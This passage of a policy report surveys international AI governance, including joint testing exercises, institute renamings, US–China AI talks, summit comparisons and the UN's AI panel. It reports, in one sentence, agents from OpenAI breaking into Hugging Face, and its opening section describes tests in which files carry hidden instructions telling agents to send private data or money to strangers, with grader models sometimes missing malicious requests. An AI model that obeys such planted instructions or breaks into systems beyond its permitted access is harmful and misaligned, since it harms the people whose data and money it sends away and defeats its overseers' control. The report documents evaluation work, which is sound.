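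It was also missing from the list for the third and largest exercise, which members published in July 2025, although the teams used some American test software. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or banking software. Each agent got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. Some tasks were open requests for help with a crime. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's private data or money to a stranger. A third group required care, such as asking which of two people with the same name should get a confidential message.

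The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which involved only conversation, the best scores reached about 99%. The new figures somewhat overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled a harmless task. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance.

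The Canadian team noticed that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It concluded that the agents were worse at using tools in Farsi, not more careful, and would probably become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. Someone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

Two other models graded the agents' work, and people checked the grades. Depending on the language, one model's grades differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23 to 41%. Where they differed, the models' grades were usually too lenient. In one case, a grading model did not flag a request to move money from stolen accounts as malicious.

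In the exercise's cybersecurity strand, three members set two models a series of hacking puzzles. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), hardly improved its results. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate the models' abilities. The write-up also has a small contradiction, in its advice to future testers, about which model did worse when the testers made its output more random.

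### A new name and a narrower purpose

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Four months later, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network also dropped the word "safety" that December, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the network's work as a way to build public trust, which would help people adopt AI and create jobs.

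The American government was blunter about its aims. CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

The new name probably helped to keep the United States in the network. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego, and the administration would have found it awkward to host a "safety" network after removing the word from its own institute. Without the United States, the network would have lost the government closest to most frontier developers. But its members now have a much stronger mandate to measure AI than to decide what anyone should do about the results.

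In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe it well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not agreed on whether a test should start from an account of how the ability it measures could cause harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

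The network finished its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, twenty months after its first meeting. It gives sensible advice to outside evaluators who run ready-made tests with automatic grading, such as checking that a test isn't so easy that every good model passes it and comparing a sample of the automatic grades with human ones. The guide doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, or how to interpret results. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

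### Whether anyone acted on the results

No developer seems to have publicly delayed or changed a release because of a joint test. The tests were very unlikely to have that effect, because Llama 3.1 had already been available for months when the institutes examined it, and the third exercise identified its models only by letters, so outsiders could not press their developers to fix anything. The institutes also said they were studying testing methods more than the models themselves.

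The joint tests don't seem to have changed a rule either. So far, existing rules and guidance have mostly influenced the network's work instead. The network's guide draws on draft American guidance and cites the EU's code of practice, which already required tests to be valid and reproducible. The joint tests may yet influence regulation in the EU, whose AI Office helped to run the cybersecurity strand, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Commission can now fine frontier developers, and it will need test results that hold up when a company challenges them.

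Individual institutes have achieved more. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect. But the British institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Britain was coordinating the network at the time and the United States was a member, but membership did not oblige either country to share access with the other.

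Some pairs of members are building closer ties. In October 2026, Britain and Canada said they would explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

### How the AI summits changed the subject

The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the Paris one the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi one the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In New Delhi, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to spend around $100 billion.

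The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host largely chooses the agenda. France and India both wanted investment, and nobody had the job of reminding them of earlier commitments. That made it easy to drop, without explanation, the promise ministers had made in Seoul to discuss shared risk thresholds in Paris. The broader agenda did give more countries a reason to attend. A country with no frontier developer has little reason to join a meeting about testing frontier models, but it may well care about jobs or access to computing power.

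The International AI Safety Report lasted better because it had a chair, a secretariat in the British institute and its own publication schedule. The network of institutes has also come to depend less on the summits. It met in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego in December 2025 and Seoul in July 2026, each time alongside a machine learning conference that many of its researchers would have attended anyway.

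### Two years without US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

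Accounts differ on what went wrong in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American side as generalists too, from the White House and the State Department. It argues that the channel ended with the Biden administration because no agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models was responsible for it. The second account better explains why nobody revived the talks, since a mismatch between delegations is easy to correct at the next meeting.

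Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". CAISI knows the most about testing models, but it can't stop a release, and it can test models only if developers agree. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has the president's confidence but only a small staff. In China, several ministries and security agencies share responsibility for AI, and none clearly has the job of evaluating frontier models.

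Suppose a Chinese official warns that a new model can disable power stations. The American who could judge the warning has no authority to promise anything in response, and the one with that authority would have to rely on someone else's judgment. The US Energy Department's nuclear agency partly solves this problem, because it has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. Asia Society therefore suggests nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a promising early subject for experts from both countries to discuss, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread.

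Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months later. China's commerce ministry said the first round took place within the September trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This arrangement gives the AI talks some continuity, because trade negotiators already meet regularly and have their leaders' attention, but it also exposes the talks to tariff disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks, which will be hard if the same officials handle both.

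It isn't clear how much authority the American negotiators have. In the same week that Bessent was proposing a way for the U.S. and China to notify each other of AI incidents, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The two governments scheduled the next round for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 17 November EconoTimes still listed it as due, and the caption to Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese outlet Caixin did the same a week later. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen between those dates, but by early December neither government seems to have announced that the officials' round had taken place. The officials may have met privately, or the governments may have treated the Shenzhen discussions as the second round. If they missed the date, the dialogue had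 fallen behind schedule by its second round.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend modest talks in which experts meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would have to trade concessions. Some Chinese experts want something similar. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, for example, proposes technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Such talks need little trust, and a dispute over chips is less likely to end them. They would not stop a race that both governments want to win, but in an emergency an American official would at least know whom to call in Beijing and whether that person understood the problem.

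### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in 2010 to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. They met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. About fifty countries took part. Besides issuing a joint statement, leaders pledged action in their own countries, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium or converting a research reactor to safer fuel. From 2012, groups of willing states also made joint pledges without waiting for everyone to agree.

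By the last summit, the White House had counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three and reported that states had fulfilled nearly three-quarters of them. Obama said that governments had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. The material totaled over 3.8 tons, enough for more than 150 bombs.

These figures may overstate what the summits achieved, because states reported on their own progress and chose their own pledges, so some probably promised what they already planned to do. The United States had also been removing such material from other countries for years before 2010. But the dates suggest that the summits sped up removals. At the first summit, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the second, and it shipped out the last of it days before that summit opened. Most of the world's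 bomb material was in military stocks, which the summits hardly addressed.

The organisers knew that the 2016 nuclear security summit would be the last, so they tried to hand over the work. Leaders adopted action plans for five organisations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and about forty states set up a contact group of officials. Leaders had used every summit to urge states to ratify a stricter version of the treaty on protecting nuclear material, and it took effect five weeks after the last one, once enough states had ratified it.

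The binding treaty has lasted better than some of the cooperation. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit. Russia and the United States also led a partnership against nuclear terrorism, which was one of the five organisations with an action plan, but it suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, found that nuclear security was getting worse in dozens of countries. The end of the summits may have contributed, since a minister who neglected a pledge no longer had to face fifty leaders two years later. Wars and political instability also played a part.

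The AI summits could borrow the practice of asking each leader to finish a concrete step before arriving. For example, a country could pass a testing law, or set up an incident office and have it answer a practice alert. Shipping a dangerous model abroad, as Ukraine did with its uranium, might not remove it from the country, because copies may remain.

### The UN panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two standing bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that summarises the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss that evidence. Its first two meetings were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

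The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can therefore outlast a change of government in any one country, but it started without the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a government or a company to do anything. The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion, and governments are to agree on some common understandings in time for a wider UN review of digital policy in 2027.

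There is little sign yet that the panel has affected any government's conduct. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September that AI should be something that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg notes that Xi used very similar words at the White House the next day. But Xi probably didn't get the idea from the panel, because China had been calling for human control of AI since at least 2023.

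The UN bodies also have a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It appeals to developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it. Governments with small foreign ministries may not be able to send experts to all these bodies. A country can also choose the body that requires the least from its members.

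### Whether talking replaces acting

Critics of this activity can cite the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 member states, regular sessions, a budget and a mandate to negotiate, but has not produced a treaty since 1996. Any member can block a decision, and usually at least one does. Staff and money keep a body running whether or not it is useful. Meetings, like pledges, can also reduce the pressure on ministers to take harder steps.

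Delay is especially harmful in AI. The network of institutes took 20 months to write a guide to the simplest kind of test, and by then developers were selling agents that the guide didn't cover. The autonomous weapons talks have gone on for 13 years without agreement on whether the result will be binding.

However, talks replace action only if governments would have acted without them. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States and China weren't talking about AI safety. They agreed on no limits or inspections, and did not even have a channel for reporting accidents. Other things also kept them apart, so those two years are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that governments do more when they stop talking.

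Talks are more likely to replace action when nobody has to report what changed between meetings. Dario Amodei proposed at the Security Council that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build the means to verify them. That would give each round of talks something to finish. The network could give its own meetings a similar goal by having each member report every year which model or rule had changed because of a joint test. Most members would probably have had nothing to report for the first three tests.
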